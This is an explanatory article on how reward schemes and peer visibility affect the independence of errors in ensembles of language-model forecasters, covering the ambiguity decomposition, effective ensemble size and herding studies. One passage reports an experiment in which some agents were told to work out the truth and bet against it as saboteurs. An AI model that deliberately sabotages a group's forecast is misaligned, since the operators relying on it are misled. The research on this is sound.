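# Reward schemes that keep the errors of AI forecasting ensembles independent

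## What an ensemble gains when its errors differ

An ensemble is a group of forecasters whose forecasts are combined into one, usually by taking a simple average. In 1907 Francis Galton described a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth where visitors guessed the weight of an ox, and the crowd's combined guess was less than 1% too high (Reia and Fontanari, *Wisdom of crowds*, 2020). Builders of AI forecasting systems now put one question to several language models, or several times to one model, and average the resulting probabilities.

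Suppose ten language models face a question from a 2025 forecasting tournament: will the chat company Discord announce before July 1 that it plans to list its shares? Each model writes down a probability and can revise it after reading the other nine. The operator acts on the average of the ten. If nine of the models took their number from the tenth, the operator has in effect one forecast. The operator decides whether to reward each model for its own accuracy, only the most accurate model, or all of them for the group's result. That choice changes what a model gains by copying the others or departing from them.

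Any such payoff needs a measure of accuracy, and two are standard. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Despite its name, it is a penalty, as Douven notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 0.9 scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it does not. Higher is better, and a forecaster that gave probability 0 to something that happens scores minus infinity. Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds.

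### The gain from averaging

For squared error the gain from averaging has an exact formula. Write pᵢ for the forecast of member i, p̄ for the average of all the forecasts and y for the outcome. Each member's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the outcome:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

Square both sides and take the mean over the members. The cross term contains the mean of (pᵢ − p̄), which is zero because deviations from an average cancel. Rearranged, the rest reads:

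(p̄ − y)² = mean of (pᵢ − y)² − mean of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The error of an ensemble's average forecast equals the average error of its members minus the spread of their forecasts around that average. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived this for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They called the spread term the ambiguity, so the identity is known as the ambiguity decomposition. Writers on the wisdom of crowds call the same identity the diversity prediction theorem.

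If two members of an ensemble forecast an event at 0.5 and 0.9 and it happens, their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. The ensemble's forecast is their mean, 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. The difference, 0.04, is the spread of the forecasts, measured as their average squared distance from the mean. Each forecast lies 0.2 from the mean, and 0.2 squared is 0.04. If the event had not happened, the members' average squared error would have been 0.53 and the ensemble's 0.49, which is also a difference of 0.04.

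Since the spread does not depend on the outcome, an operator can measure it as soon as the forecasts come in. Krogh and Vedelsby estimated it from unlabeled examples. The spread is also never negative, so the error of the average forecast is never larger than the members' average error. The average forecast can easily do worse than the best member, which in the example had an error of 0.01 against the ensemble's 0.09. In almost ten thousand forecasts of economic indicators by professional economists, Reia and Fontanari found that the crowd beat every one of its members less than 2% of the time.

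It is tempting to read the formula as advice to increase the spread. Changing the two forecasts a little shows what can go wrong (the event happens in every row):

| Forecasts | Average error of members | Spread | Error of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.4 and 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

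In the second row, the spread grows because one member has become more accurate, and the ensemble improves. In the third, the two members move apart by equal amounts. The spread more than doubles but the ensemble's forecast is still 0.7, so a bonus for spread would have rewarded them without improving the forecast. In the last row, the spread is just as large and the ensemble's forecast is clearly worse. More spread helps only when the members' own accuracy does not fall by as much.

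The core of the standard criticism is that the decomposition is arithmetic and explains nothing. Reia and Fontanari point out that nobody can vary the spread while holding the average error fixed, since both come from the same set of forecasts. In their data on nominal GDP forecasts, a larger spread went with a larger crowd error. This rules out reading a large spread as a sign of a good forecast, but it doesn't show that disagreement caused the error, because a quarter that is hard to predict tends to raise both.

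Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) reach a similar view in their machine-learning paper *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. They extend the identity, treat diversity as one quantity to trade off against the others, and argue against maximising it. In one experiment, on recognising handwritten digits, an ensemble of small neural networks was much more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones but did worse because its members were individually weaker.

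This form of the identity also requires using squared error with a simple average. Wood and colleagues show that the matching way to combine forecasts for the log score is a normalised geometric mean, which turns forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 into 0.75. A simple average still does no worse on the log score than its members do on average, but the size of the gain depends on the outcome, so nobody can compute it in advance.

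### How many forecasters an ensemble is worth

The decomposition covers one question at a time. Over many questions the useful quantity is the error correlation, written ρ, which measures how strongly two forecasters tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Suppose that the errors of each of N forecasters have variance σ² and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors then contains N terms of σ², one for each forecaster, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

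(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With independent errors the bracket is 1 and the variance falls in proportion to N. With correlated errors the group does only as well as a smaller number of independent forecasters would, namely

effective number of forecasters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten models with ρ = 0.7, this is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more models helps little. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by N gives 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), which rises towards 1/ρ as N grows but never exceeds it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim give the short proof in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers.

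| Error correlation ρ | 2 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If an operator lowers the error correlation among ten models from ρ = 0.7 to 0.5, the effective number of independent models rises to 1.8. Even a thousand models would not reach 1.8 if the correlation stayed at 0.7. A payoff that keeps error correlation low could therefore be worth more than a larger ensemble.

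*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to survey sampling, where Leslie Kish set it out in 1965. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies the same problem for expert advice and calls the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide "remarkably low".

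*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a simple case of equal correlation. Each model's tendency to err on a question is the sum of two random parts, one common to all the models, with a share ρ of the variance, and one specific to that model, with the remaining 1 − ρ. Averaging the models shrinks the specific parts but does not reduce the common part.

The effective number assumes equal variances and equal correlations, which real groups of models do not have. It also leaves out any bias that all the forecasters share on every question, because correlation measures only how errors vary around their mean. Ten models that all put every probability 0.1 too high could have uncorrelated errors and an average that is still 0.1 too high. The effective number does not measure the group's accuracy either. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a majority vote of three leading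 models with an effective number of 1.4 was right on 93.3% of the comparisons, while a mixed group of eleven with an effective number of 3.8 was right on 91.5%, because the three were individually more accurate.

On yes/no questions, forecasters' errors can be correlated even when no one has made a mistake. Two forecasters who know that a coin is fair will both say 0.5 on every toss, so their errors will be identical, with a correlation of 1. Their shared error comes from the randomness of the toss, which no payoff can remove. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measures error as forecast minus outcome and reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models. Part of that correlation therefore comes from chance in the events themselves.

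### Different reports, different errors, different information

Diversity in an ensemble can mean any of three things, and a reward that produces one does not necessarily produce the others.

The easiest difference to observe is in the reports, and the spread measures it. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, compared models in this way on 113 tournament questions, including the Discord question. They then searched for the best team of five forecasts. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, yet leaving it out hurt the team's performance the most, and its probabilities differed more than most from those of the other leading models. That fits the idea that different reports have different errors. But the differences were measured only between forecasts, the sample was small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the ranking.

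Differences in errors can be seen only after the outcomes are known, and only over many questions. Douven measured them directly by correlating the squared errors of 15 language models on 94 questions, then trained a simple statistical model to weight their forecasts. The weights were larger for models whose errors were less similar to the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48) and had almost no relation to the models' individual accuracy. With only 15 models, this result is suggestive at most, but it is evidence about errors and does not depend on the identity.

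Reports can also converge without reducing the error they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had teams of copies of the same model estimate quantities that nobody can look up, such as the number of objects of some kind in the world. They split each error into a part that every copy shared on that question and a remainder. Three rounds of debate cut the spread within a team by 93% but left the shared part essentially unchanged. Averaging could already remove the remainder, and only the remainder, so most of the disagreement that debate erased was noise around a common mistake. These were numerical estimates, not probabilities, but the same lesson applies to probability forecasts.

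The operator ultimately wants forecasters with different information. A private signal is evidence that only one forecaster has, and a common signal is evidence that all of them have. Two models that read the same article may report 0.6 and 0.7 because of randomness in how they generate text, in which case the operator learns nothing new about the event from their disagreement. Models can also give identical reports when they have different information. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two models each find a separate, independent piece of evidence that would raise its probability to 0.7. Both report 0.7, so their average is 0.7 and their spread is zero, but someone who held both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 7/3 by 7/3, and arrive at about 0.84. A bonus for disagreement would push these two good forecasters away from the right answer.

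### Where shared error comes from

Apart from chance in the events, one of the three main reasons forecasters share errors is that they have similar training. Spiro suggests that models from different companies err together because they learned from much of the same internet text, companies tuned them on human feedback in similar ways, and their designs are alike, but does not separate these explanations.

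Models' errors can also be correlated because the models use the same evidence. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information, and *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of financial consultants who all work from one dataset. The 2021 paper also proves that a common source can produce any pattern of correlation. An operator therefore cannot rule out shared evidence from the correlations alone, and would have to change what the models read and see whether their errors change.

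The last is that forecasters see each other's answers. This can lead to herding, in which members move their answers towards each other's until the group holds fewer separate pieces of information than it has members. If the two models with separate evidence exchanged it, both would report 0.84 and the average would be right. But information is lost when a model replaces its own evidence with another model's conclusion. If the second model repeats the first one's 0.7, its own evidence never reaches the operator, who sees the same two numbers as before and cannot tell that any evidence is missing.

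A reward affects some of these causes more than others. It acts most directly on copying, because it determines whether a model that reads nine other forecasts earns the most by repeating, correcting or ignoring them. When models choose their own searches, a reward can also act on shared evidence by making it worthwhile to look where the others have not. A reward offered only when a model answers cannot change what the model learned from shared training data. To do that, the reward would have to be applied during training, where it would alter the model itself.

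## How similar the errors of language models are before they see each other

A reward given when models answer applies to models that already share errors. Copies of one model share most of their errors even when they answer separately, and models from different companies still share many of theirs. The exact figures can be misleading because some common measures count agreement on the right answer as a shared error.

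### Telling shared errors from shared correctness

Raw agreement is the most obvious measure of how similar models' errors are, but a poor one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that agreement rises with accuracy even when the models' mistakes are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, while two that are each right half the time will both be right on only 25%.

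*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on a large multiple-choice test, pairs matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. Among 349 models on a harder test, the figures were 42% and 13%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, matched on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. More accurate pairs also matched more often, even after controlling for shared companies and designs. An operator would normally start by picking the most accurate models, and so is likely to get models that share more of their errors.

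Random picking is a weak benchmark, though, because almost any model is prone to pick certain wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' wrong answers to the same question to estimate how often a pair's wrong answers should match. They scored the excess over that estimate on a scale where 0 means no more matching than expected and 1 is the maximum. They also sorted pairs among 38 models by how different their free writing was. Pairs whose texts differed most in meaning had almost the same excess as the most similar pairs (0.139 against 0.141). The excess varied more with differences in the patterns of wording, which they measured with a file-compression program. It fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar.

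None of this works on yes/no questions, where two wrong answers always match. The usual measure for those questions is the correlation between the two models' errors, with each wrong answer recorded as 1 and each right answer as 0. If every question is equally hard, independent models have an expected correlation of zero, however accurate they are. But if two models each have a 95% chance of being right on half the questions and a 45% chance on the other half, and their errors are independent on any given question, their correlation is 0.30, purely because some questions are harder.

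*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) examines this problem using data from 72 language models. When its statistical model accounts for question difficulty, the excess similarity shrinks or reverses. But the difficulty estimates come from the same language models' answers, so the conclusion depends on which ones the researcher includes. Whether difficulty explains the similarity matters less to an ensemble's operator, because models that are each right 45% of the time on a hard question will tend to vote for the wrong answer, whatever made the question hard.

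Researchers who compare probabilities often measure similarity without using the outcomes. They correlate the forecasts or compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average relative entropy (the expected difference in log score) of each forecast from the midpoint of the two. Identical forecasts have a divergence of 0, and forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 have a divergence of about 0.10, using natural logarithms. Either measure can give the same value for two accurate forecasters as for two that make the same errors.

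Correlating the forecast errors brings the outcomes back in, but it also brings in chance. If q is the true probability of an event, a model's error splits into its own mistake and a part that is identical for every model:

p − y = (p − q) + (q − y)

Let c be the average variance of the chance part and v the variance of each model's own mistakes. Even if the models' mistakes are independent, their errors have a correlation of c/(c + v). If c = 0.15 and a typical mistake is 0.2, then v = 0.04 and the correlation is 0.79.

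| Measure | Uses outcomes? | What makes models look alike without a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | No | Both models are accurate |
| Same wrong answer when both err | Yes | Some wrong options are tempting; on yes/no questions the rate is always 100% |
| Correlation of right and wrong answers | Yes | Some questions are harder than others |
| Correlation of forecast errors | Yes | Chance in the events |
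| Correlation of forecasts | No | Both models can tell likely events from unlikely ones |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (low means alike) | No | Both models are close to the true probability |

### Copies of one model, and models from different families

Begin and colleagues measured the error correlation among ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on TruthfulQA questions that each offered one true and one false answer. The correlation was ρ = 0.70, which makes the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. However, this was a small model answering trivia with known answers, not forecasting. TruthfulQA is also built around popular misconceptions, so it may bring out the false beliefs that models pick up from shared training text.

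The copies could also influence each other through the price in a simulated market. They took turns trading, a formula set the price, and each copy saw the current price before it traded. Their errors were still correlated when each copy answered alone. The correlation was 0.59 for Llama and averaged 0.68 over four small model families, with Mistral the highest at 0.83. For pairs from different families, it was 0.40.

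At a correlation of 0.40, ten models would be worth about 2.2 independent ones, but only if all ten came from different families. In a team of five copies of Llama and five of Qwen, another small model, 20 of the 45 pairs consist of two copies of the same model. The average correlation would be closer to 0.49, and the team would be worth about 1.9 independent models.

Adding copies had no measurable effect. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies got between 66.0% and 69.6% of questions right, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone, and the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. The ten copies were all correct or all wrong far more often than independent forecasters would have been.

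Begin and colleagues investigated where this similarity comes from by comparing saved versions of three models from before and after preference optimization. Developers usually apply this step after training a model on example answers, and it trains the model to favour the kind of answer that raters preferred over another. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures. It assumes that ten copies vote and the operator uses the share of votes as the forecast, so the expected squared error is e² + e(1 − e)(1 + 9ρ)/10, where e is the error rate of one copy.

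| Model | Error correlation, before → after | Accuracy of one copy, before → after | Implied squared error of ten copies, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64.4% → 66.7% | 0.265 → 0.293 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 → 0.75 | 67.9% → 78.1% | 0.216 → 0.180 |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8B | 0.18 → 0.64 | 54.3% → 58.8% | 0.274 → 0.333 |

Preference optimization made single copies more accurate in all three cases, but it also made their errors more alike. For the two small models, the group's implied forecast got worse even though each copy improved. For the large model, the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of independence. The Princeton figures deserve the least weight because that model started close to guessing.

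Begin and colleagues attribute the rise to preference optimization, which they say concentrates a model's probability on the answers raters like, so separate samples more often give the same answer. This is plausible, but the before-and-after comparison covers only copies of the same model, so it does not show that preference optimization leads models from different companies to make similar errors.

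Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, from 0.3 to 1.0 also cut Llama's correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and hardly changed its accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%.

The same paper also tested ways to make the copies in a market differ. Varying their temperatures between 0.2 and 1.8 lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.45, and accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 70.4% for uniform copies. Giving them ten roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation to 0.44, and accuracy was 73.2%. The margins of error on all these accuracies overlap. Mixing Llama with Qwen gave the lowest correlation, 0.40.

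The result for roles may not generalize. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs written by twelve models on 224 problems and found that the prompting strategy had a negligible effect on whether the programs failed together. The choice of model mattered most. Even so, voting gained less than half of what it would have gained if failures were independent, and no group beat the best single model.

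In some markets, Begin and colleagues told part of the group to work out the truth and bet against it. The errors of these saboteurs had a correlation of −0.33 with those of the honest agents, far lower than any honest method achieved. A bonus based only on low correlation would therefore have favoured the saboteurs.

The paper also compared the market with a debate in which agents read each other's answers. With one saboteur among ten agents, debate was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. With nine saboteurs, debate fell to 44.0% and the market to 59.6%. The market's accuracy rose to 75.2% when a programmed rule made the saboteurs skip any trade once the price of the true answer passed 0.65. These results don't show how a market's payoff changes what models report, because the models only stated an answer and a confidence, and a fixed formula placed the bets.

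Models' errors were also similar on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models grading answers was worth about 2.2 independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but that figure overstates the accuracy a better voting rule could reach, because one of 15 models will sometimes be right by luck.

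### Forecasts of real events

Spiro's correlation of 0.77 comes from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which each gave probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro also calculated the correlation without the questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. It rose slightly, to 0.78. This check is imperfect because it removes easy questions as well as leaked ones.

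Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from chance in the outcomes, which affects all the models' errors. The human forecasters on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, and the three models averaged about 0.175. Taking the human crowd's forecast as the true probability gives c = 0.084 and c + v = 0.175, so models with independent mistakes would still have shown a correlation of about 0.48. The observed 0.77 then implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between the models' own mistakes. This estimate is crude, since the crowd was not perfect and may have had news that the models lacked, but it suggests that the models share a lot of real error, though less than 0.77 would indicate.

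Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. People's errors on yes/no events contain the same chance term, so the comparison is fair only if the earlier research measured error in the same way. All three models also gave probabilities that were too high by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, and the 0.77 correlation does not reflect this shared bias.

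Football gives a cleaner test of what averaging gains, because the models made their forecasts before the matches. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), seven models from different companies gave probabilities of a home win, draw and away win for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.943 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0044. On a yes/no question near even odds, two forecasts about nine percentage points apart would have that divergence.

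Averaging the seven models' forecasts with equal weights improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047, on the version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. The individual models scored between 0.506 and 0.546. The ensemble beat four of the models and lost to three, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Giving the models web search helped about five times as much as averaging did, and it did not make their forecasts detectably more alike.

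With web search, the best model's forecasts two hours before kickoff scored 0.497, and bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498. Models that all come close to the bookmakers will agree because there is little left to disagree about, so the 0.943 should not be read as shared error. Telling shared error from shared accuracy requires outcomes, as the models' picks for the winners of the 12 groups show. Each of the seven models answered with and without search and under two prompts, making 28 sets of picks. All 28 named the right team in ten groups, but in Group K all 28 named Portugal and Colombia won. Even that miss may have been a sensible forecast that happened to fail.

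In *ForecastGym* (2026), averaging the forecasts of four models did not improve on the best single model. The average had a Brier score of 0.219 and the best model had 0.217. The market price scored 0.176, so a better forecast was possible.

An operator could also choose ensemble members that complement each other. Aitchison and colleagues had five models to choose from: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on forecasting questions. Each team consisted of five forecasts, with at most three from any one model. They scored all 101 possible teams on the same 113 Metaculus questions. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi.

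To see how replaceable each model was, they compared that team with the best team that excluded the model. On their scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points and excluding the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6, while excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. No other model in the pool could replace Grok, but GPT-5 and Gemini gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other.

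The replacement test can show that Grok's differences were useful because it scores teams against outcomes, which Jensen–Shannon divergence does not do. However, the researchers picked the best of 101 teams on the same questions they used to score it, which makes that team look better than it is. They treat the order of the models as reliable and the sizes of the gaps between them as rough. With 113 questions and gaps this small, even the order could change on a new set of questions.

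Douven kept all 15 models and used earlier questions to learn how much weight to give each. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the simple average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The learned weights lowered the score to 0.241. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

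Douven takes the improvement as evidence that the method exploits differences between the models' errors. The method gave larger weights to models with more independent errors, which fits that reading, though with so few models the link falls just short of the 5% significance level. Part of the gain may also come from keeping forecasts away from the extremes. A formula that used only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's forecasts scored 0.243, nearly as good as the full set of weights, and it cannot produce a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73. The models had no web search and were often confidently wrong about events after their training, so staying near 50% would have recovered much of what the average lost.

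## What happens when language models see each other's answers

Spiro found that models make similar errors even when they answer alone. Reading each other's answers can lead models to share more errors, but it also lets them correct each other. Researchers have studied this with song recommendations, exam questions, fault-finding and a few sets of real forecasts. None of these experiments varied the models' rewards. They show how models behave when copying doesn't affect their rewards, which is the behaviour a reward scheme would have to change.

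### How a group locks onto one answer

A group can lose information even when every member reasons correctly. In 1992 the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described how this happens and called it an informational cascade. Suppose an event starts at even odds and forecasters answer yes or no in turn. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and each sees all earlier answers. A forecaster whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with its own signal.

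If the first two forecasters answer yes, the third can infer that both had a yes signal. If its own signal is no, the odds of yes are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, a probability of 0.7, so it still answers yes. It would have answered yes with either signal, so its answer gives the fourth forecaster no new information. The fourth therefore faces the same choice as the third, and it and every later forecaster answer yes.

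The first two signals are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. If one is right and the other wrong, the two answers cancel and the process restarts with the next pair. A long queue of forecasters therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, and adding more forecasters doesn't reduce that. A majority vote of 101 forecasters who answered independently would almost never be wrong.

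Much of the loss comes from the yes/no format. If the forecasters reported probabilities and knew that their signals were independent, the second would report 0.84 and the third would lower this to 0.7. The fourth could tell from the drop that the third had a "no" signal. Models in a forecasting ensemble do report probabilities, but a model that sees another's 0.84 may have no information about the evidence behind it.

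### Song recommendations

In their 2006 Music Lab experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this kind of feedback on people. Participants chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets. In the markets that showed how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, the songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that social influence reduces the diversity that makes a crowd's average accurate.

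*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab for 13 language models. The task was to recommend songs, not to forecast, and it had no right answer. The researchers generated 48 new songs so that no model could know them from training. Each agent was a copy of one model with its own assigned background and taste in music. Each agent saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one.

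For each model, the researchers ran 17 separate worlds. In one of them, 1,440 agents chose without knowing each other's choices. In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, every agent saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in random order. In eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size, agents saw the same counts, but with the titles sorted by them. That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total.

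To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of the recommendations in an influence world, p, with its share in the independent world, q. They used the relative entropy,

Σ p × log(p/q)

which is zero when the two sets of shares match. They then applied the same measure to the original Music Lab data. On average, the models diverged from independent judgment about nine times as far as people did under weak influence, and four times as far under strong influence. The drop from nine to four doesn't mean that sorting the list made the models herd less. Their average divergence rose by 65%, but people's rose by much more, and the researchers found that people have a much stronger tendency to pick whatever is near the top of a list.

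More capable models herded less. Models without a reasoning mode diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far. Divergence had a rank correlation with scores on a general capability index of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, the latter just short of statistical significance. The researchers expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but warn that harder tasks and incentives to conform could increase herding.

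Early choices had lasting effects. The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's popularity in the independent world did. This was true for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and all 13 under strong influence. For people, it was true only under strong influence.

Hashemi and colleagues also checked whether the herds corrected themselves. They split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the independent ranking. In the human data, the later half matched the independent ranking more closely in 15 of 16 worlds. The rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Less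 herding did not guarantee self-correction either, though longer runs might have produced some.

The comparison with people is rough because Music Lab's participants listened to the songs and sampled as many as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to choose exactly four. When agents could choose 12, herding weakened but the main patterns remained. Each world also contained copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show how a mixed group would behave.

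### Exam questions

A recommendation count doesn't show who made the recommendations or why. *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) examined what makes a model give up its own answer for a particular peer's. The study used six sets of multiple-choice questions, some about facts and some about opinions, but none involving forecasts. A model first answered alone, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to every option. They then asked again and showed it an answer supposedly from a peer, which they had picked from the model's own list of options.

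The model changed its answer 3% of the time when the peer gave the same answer, 48% when the peer gave the model's second choice, 33% when the peer gave an option drawn at random from the model's probabilities, and 29% when the peer gave the option the model had rated least likely. Changes were most common when the model had little confidence in its own answer and had already given the peer's answer a high probability. The researchers call the probability the model had given the peer's answer the peer's "perceived confidence", but it measures how plausible the model rated that answer beforehand.

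The models also responded to how the prompt described the peer, even though the peer's expertise existed only in that description. They changed their answers 51% of the time when the peer was said to have a graduate degree and 46% when it was said to have a high school diploma. On a set of very hard science questions, they changed their answers 72% of the time when the peer was described as an expert in the right field and 46% when it was described as an expert in another field.

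Accuracy on factual questions fell significantly when the peer offered the model's second choice. This is expected because the peer was fictitious and had no evidence of its own, and a model's second choice is usually right less often than its first. The experiment therefore measures how easily a model changes its answer without good reason.

When models saw responses from several peers, they changed their answers more often if the disagreeing responses came first. When the agreeing responses came first, models changed often only if at most one or two peers agreed. Models followed the majority fairly consistently when shown counts or percentages. They changed their answers most often when shown each peer's reasons, even when more peers agreed with them than disagreed. Prompting models to herd more or to herd less had little effect.

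Herding was not always harmful. When Cho and colleagues combined the settings that encouraged it most, 63% of answers changed and group accuracy was the highest they measured, though only 29%. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports a similar result for groups working on a card-selection task. Language models followed their peers more closely than people did, which helped when the majority had a better answer, but a single harmful switch could leave the group performing worse than its best member.

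### Finding the cause of a failure

In a real ensemble, each model's peers have looked at the problem themselves. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, studied teams of AI agents that had worked on a task together and failed. Each agent voted on which part of the system had caused the failure, and a formula combined the votes. The agents were diagnosing rather than forecasting, but each failure had a right answer and the group reached a verdict, so the study can show how contact between agents affects the verdict's accuracy.

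The researchers compared two conditions, using three models on three sets of failures drawn from a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, a simulated rehabilitation clinic, and general tasks. In one condition, each agent wrote its own review of the session and then voted. In the other, each agent also read everyone else's reviews before voting.

| Failures and model | Unanimous votes, before → after reading | Individual votes exactly right, before → after | Change in group accuracy, points |
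|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% → 55% | 35% → 9% | −49.0 |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 120B | 0% → 43% | 41% → 12% | −49.0 |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 20B | 4% → 30% | 31% → 35% | −12.7 |
| Clinic, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39% → 69% | 32% → 31% | −5.3 |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS 120B | 10% → 62% | 11% → 26% | −2.0 |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS 20B | 31% → 79% | 5% → 11% | +1.3 |
| General, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27% → 57% | 21% → 22% | +2.5 |
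| General, GPT-OSS 120B | 23% → 69% | 20% → 36% | +1.7 |
| General, GPT-OSS 20B | 36% → 73% | 18% → 27% | −3.3 |

Unanimity rose in all nine cases. Group accuracy fell in six, although only the three drops on the trading failures were statistically significant.

The trading sessions contained a harmless oddity, a data feed that reported financial results from the future. Most agents mentioned it in their reviews. Agents voting alone still named whatever they thought most serious, usually the real culprit. After reading that most of their peers had flagged the "Fundamentals Analyst" over the oddity, they added that analyst to their votes. The votes still included the culprit, but the analyst now received as much support, and the group reached the wrong verdict. With DeepSeek, accuracy fell from about 85% to 36%.

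Individual votes sometimes improved when group accuracy did not. On general tasks, the share of GPT-OSS 120B's individual votes that were exactly right rose from 20% to 36% after the models read each other's answers, but group accuracy barely changed. On the trading failures, GPT-OSS 20B's individual votes became slightly more accurate while the group became less accurate. In both cases, average individual accuracy would have made sharing answers look useful.

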